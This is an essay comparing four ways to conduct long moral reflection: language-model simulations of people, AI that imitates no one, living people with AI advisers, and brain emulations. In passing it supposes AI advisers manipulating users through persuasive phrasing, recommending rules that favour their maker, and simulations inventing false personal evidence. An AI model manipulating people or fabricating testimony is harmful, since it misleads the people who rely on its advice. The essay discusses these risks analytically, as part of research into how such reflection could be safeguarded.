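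One commenter objected that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that AIs may learn to be so persuasive that people cannot resist bad arguments that sound good, and that some people may use new technology to make their present values permanent. Society can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but it could not later correct values that had been made permanent.

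*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the opposing view. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science like any other, with no special method, and advances through many small contributions. If he is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on parts of a problem at once. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be correct. A reply points out that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has at least an idealized mathematical rule for learning from evidence, but nobody has anything similar for philosophy.

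Dai also worries about AI that developers train to serve people. Nobody has settled what values are, so a good philosopher should be unsure whether serving human wishes is always right. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that training an AI to have no such doubts may suppress or distort its reasoning about ethics. A commenter replies that developers might avoid the conflict by keeping systems that do philosophical research separate from systems that act. Simulations of people that run on an assistant model could inherit the same distortion.

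Dai's argument supports simulations only if they reproduce whatever has allowed humans to make progress, and nobody knows what that is. Supporters might say that the argument helps them because simulations are modelled on humans, but a simulation based on records of what a person said and wrote may leave it out. A sufficiently complete emulation would include it, even if nobody had identified it, because an emulation copies the brain.

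A rough formula shows what is at stake. Let h be the chance that the target would make progress, n the chance that a new kind of mind would, and q the chance that the imitation has kept whatever makes the difference. The simulation's chance is then

p = qh + (1 − q)n

If h is 0.7 and n is 0.3, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers p from 0.66 to 0.42. People who agree with Bentham's Bulldog would put n at least as high as h, in which case a closer resemblance to the target would not raise p. Those who agree with Dai have to ask how high q is, and the known errors are not encouraging. Simulated people hold opinions that fit together too well, and the models tested on Reddit arguments undervalued replies in unfamiliar words.

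Past human progress in philosophy is only partial evidence that even a perfect copy of a person would reflect well. People made that progress in communities, over generations, with young critics replacing old authorities. No individual has ever thought for a thousand years, so we have no historical evidence that anyone would do it well. Dai also notes that human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. The evidence therefore applies only to some people and some ways of thinking, and it applies less strongly to a simulation of someone chosen for other reasons.

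### Living people with AI advisers

Unlike a simulation, a living person doesn't have to be shown to match anyone else. If Elena reads for ten years with an AI's help and gives up her rule against killing, the new view is hers, and researchers have no original to check it against. She also already has whatever lets people make progress when they reflect on their values.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said he expects AI advisers to extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of opinion, including philosophy and foreign affairs. His longest example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when advisers could have forecast the consequences of delay. Officials who feared blame for a panic could then have cited the forecast to defend a quick response. He added that people would need ways to test this advice. For example, they would have reason to be suspicious if they asked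 a chatbot how to regulate the company that made it and it recommended rules that suit the company.

Philosophers already use such help. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. Robert Wiblin, summarizing a February 2026 interview with MacAskill, calls ChatGPT "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy. The philosopher Dan Kaufman (2026) complains that colleagues who sympathize with the practice make excuses for it, for instance by comparing it to a spell-checker. His complaint points to a limit on this option, since a person who only approves arguments that an AI has written is closer to accepting the AI's conclusions than to reaching their own.

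Deliberation by living people would be slow. Even if AI help doubled the pace of human thought, MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would take 5,000. Living people also have motives that distort their thinking. Dai describes morality as largely a status game, in which people adopt values partly to raise their standing, and few will admit this because doing so would lower it. A faithful simulation would still write as if it had this motive, even though it has no standing to lose.

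Living people can also be manipulated. The AI Carlsmith describes, which can predict the effect of every phrasing, could lead Elena to almost any view while she felt she was thinking for herself. If millions of people used the same adviser, its bias would affect them all, much as a shared model's bias affects every simulated citizen. But living people can compare advisers, talk to friends who use none, and drop an adviser that seems to be pushing them, whereas a simulated person cannot leave the model it runs on.

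### Waiting for emulations

Carlsmith suggests first building AIs that are safe and useful without being very human-like, then using them to find a way to handle the questions that need more human-like judgement. Emulation is one of the ways he mentions. The AIs' help could shorten the wait for it, which neuroscientists currently put at decades.

A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* wants a ban on artificial general intelligence for at least a very long time, and thinks it may never be right to make an AI more capable than humanity unless it is a continuation of a human, such as an upload. Another forum participant says Dai's first choice is to pause AI development and work on making humans more intelligent.

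Waiting for emulations would be as hard to enforce as a long pause for reflection, and it would not remove the risk of manipulation. Researchers would probably use advanced AI to develop emulations, so people need AIs that don't manipulate them before emulations exist, as Carlsmith points out.

Emulations would raise the most serious moral questions about the deliberators themselves. An accurate copy of Elena's brain would probably feel whatever she would feel, including boredom, loneliness and fear of being switched off. If 1,000 emulations each thought for 10,000 years and were in distress for 1% of that time, they would experience 100,000 years of distress in total. Nobody knows whether language-model simulations or other AIs feel anything. If moral insight turns out to require feelings, Bentham's Bulldog would create conscious AIs to do the reflecting. AI that imitates no one would then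 raise the same moral questions as emulations.

### The four options together

The table compares simulations with their three rivals.

| | Simulations | AI that imitates no one | Living people helped by AI | Emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Now, with known distortions | Now, but well short of what the proposals need | Now | Probably decades away |
| What builders copy | One person's words and opinions | Human ways of reasoning in general | Nothing | The causal workings of one brain |
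| How people could find errors | Compare short reflections with the living target's | Test it on checkable questions and have experts judge its arguments | Argue with one another and change course | Compare the copy with the brain, and its early conclusions with the living person's |
| Exposure to a controller | High, since one model can write for everyone | High, since its makers choose its training and its graders | Lower, unless most people rely on one adviser | Substantial, since an operator can edit, restart or select copies |
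| Speed | From about 7 to 6,500 times a person's, depending on what counts as thought | Similar | A person's, or somewhat faster | Perhaps only a person's at first |
| Moral risk to the deliberator | Unknown | Unknown, and higher if builders make it conscious on purpose | Familiar, and people can refuse or stop | High |

The choice depends partly on what people want from the reflection. If they want correct answers to moral questions and believe such answers exist, the case is stronger for AI that imitates no one, because its builders can select it for good reasoning without having to preserve anyone's mistakes. If they want to know what particular people would conclude, the only candidates are those people themselves and simulations or emulations of them.

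Living people are the safest choice for any decision that can wait for them. Simulations' only advantages over them are speed and cost, and ratification would take up much of the time saved. For an urgent decision, a society could consult simulations and other AIs together, then choose something it could later reverse. It could do the same while waiting for emulations, since using one of the four options doesn't rule out the others.

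### Smaller jobs for simulations

Simulations can help living people think without replacing them. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* recommends starting with medium-difficulty language tasks, repeated many thousands of times, which language models already do reliably. Several useful jobs in a long reflection are tasks of this kind, and an inaccurate simulation would do less damage in them because a person makes the decision.

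One such job is to preview objections. In *Virtual Comments*, Branwen proposes a forum where writers could see simulated comments on a draft before publishing it. A model trained on the forum's archive would write what particular members might say, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Branwen himself. It would also predict each comment's votes, so that the software could discard the weak ones. The comments would disappear on publication, so a writer who wanted to keep one would have to quote or copy it and take responsibility for it.

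Branwen prefers simulating people to asking an assistant for criticism because he finds that assistants tend to be flattering or obvious. He hopes that a model playing a blunt critic will avoid this. A long reflection could use simulations of many different people in the same way. Elena might show a draft argument to a simulated Catholic bishop and a simulated army medic before showing it to real ones. She can use a good objection even if the real bishop would never have made it.

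The main danger is invented evidence. Forum members reward comments that report experience, so a model asked for a highly rated comment in Gwern Branwen's voice may write that he tried an idea more than 100 times without success. That would be very persuasive if it were true. Branwen has no sure remedy, but the simulated medic's arguments are safer to use than the medic's memories, because Elena can judge an argument herself.

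A simulation could also look for questions on which a person is likely to change their mind. Suppose Elena would change her view on 50 of 1,000 moral questions if she thought hard about each, but has time for only 100. If she picks at random, she will find about 5 of the 50. GLM-4.7, one of the models in the ChangeMyView experiment, accepted 38% of the replies that had persuaded people and 27% of those that had not. A simulation with those rates would flag about 19 of the 50 questions and 257 of the others. If she picked her 100 from the flagged questions, she would find about 7, a small gain over picking at random. A simulation that flagged half of the 50 and only 10% of the others would raise the number to about 21.

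Elena should still spend some of her time on questions picked at random. Otherwise, whoever controls the model could keep her from considering a subject by never flagging it. The random questions would also show whether the simulation was finding more changes of mind than random selection would.

The remaining job, drafting positions for a person to accept or reject, suits a simulation because people can often recognize what they think more easily than they can put it into words. But people may accept a fluent draft that they would never have written. Elena could guard against this by writing down her own answer first and asking for drafts on both sides. Researchers could also mix in drafts from simulations of strangers, without telling her which were which. If she accepted the strangers' drafts as often as her own simulation's, her agreement would show that the drafts were persuasive, but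 not that her simulation represented her views accurately.
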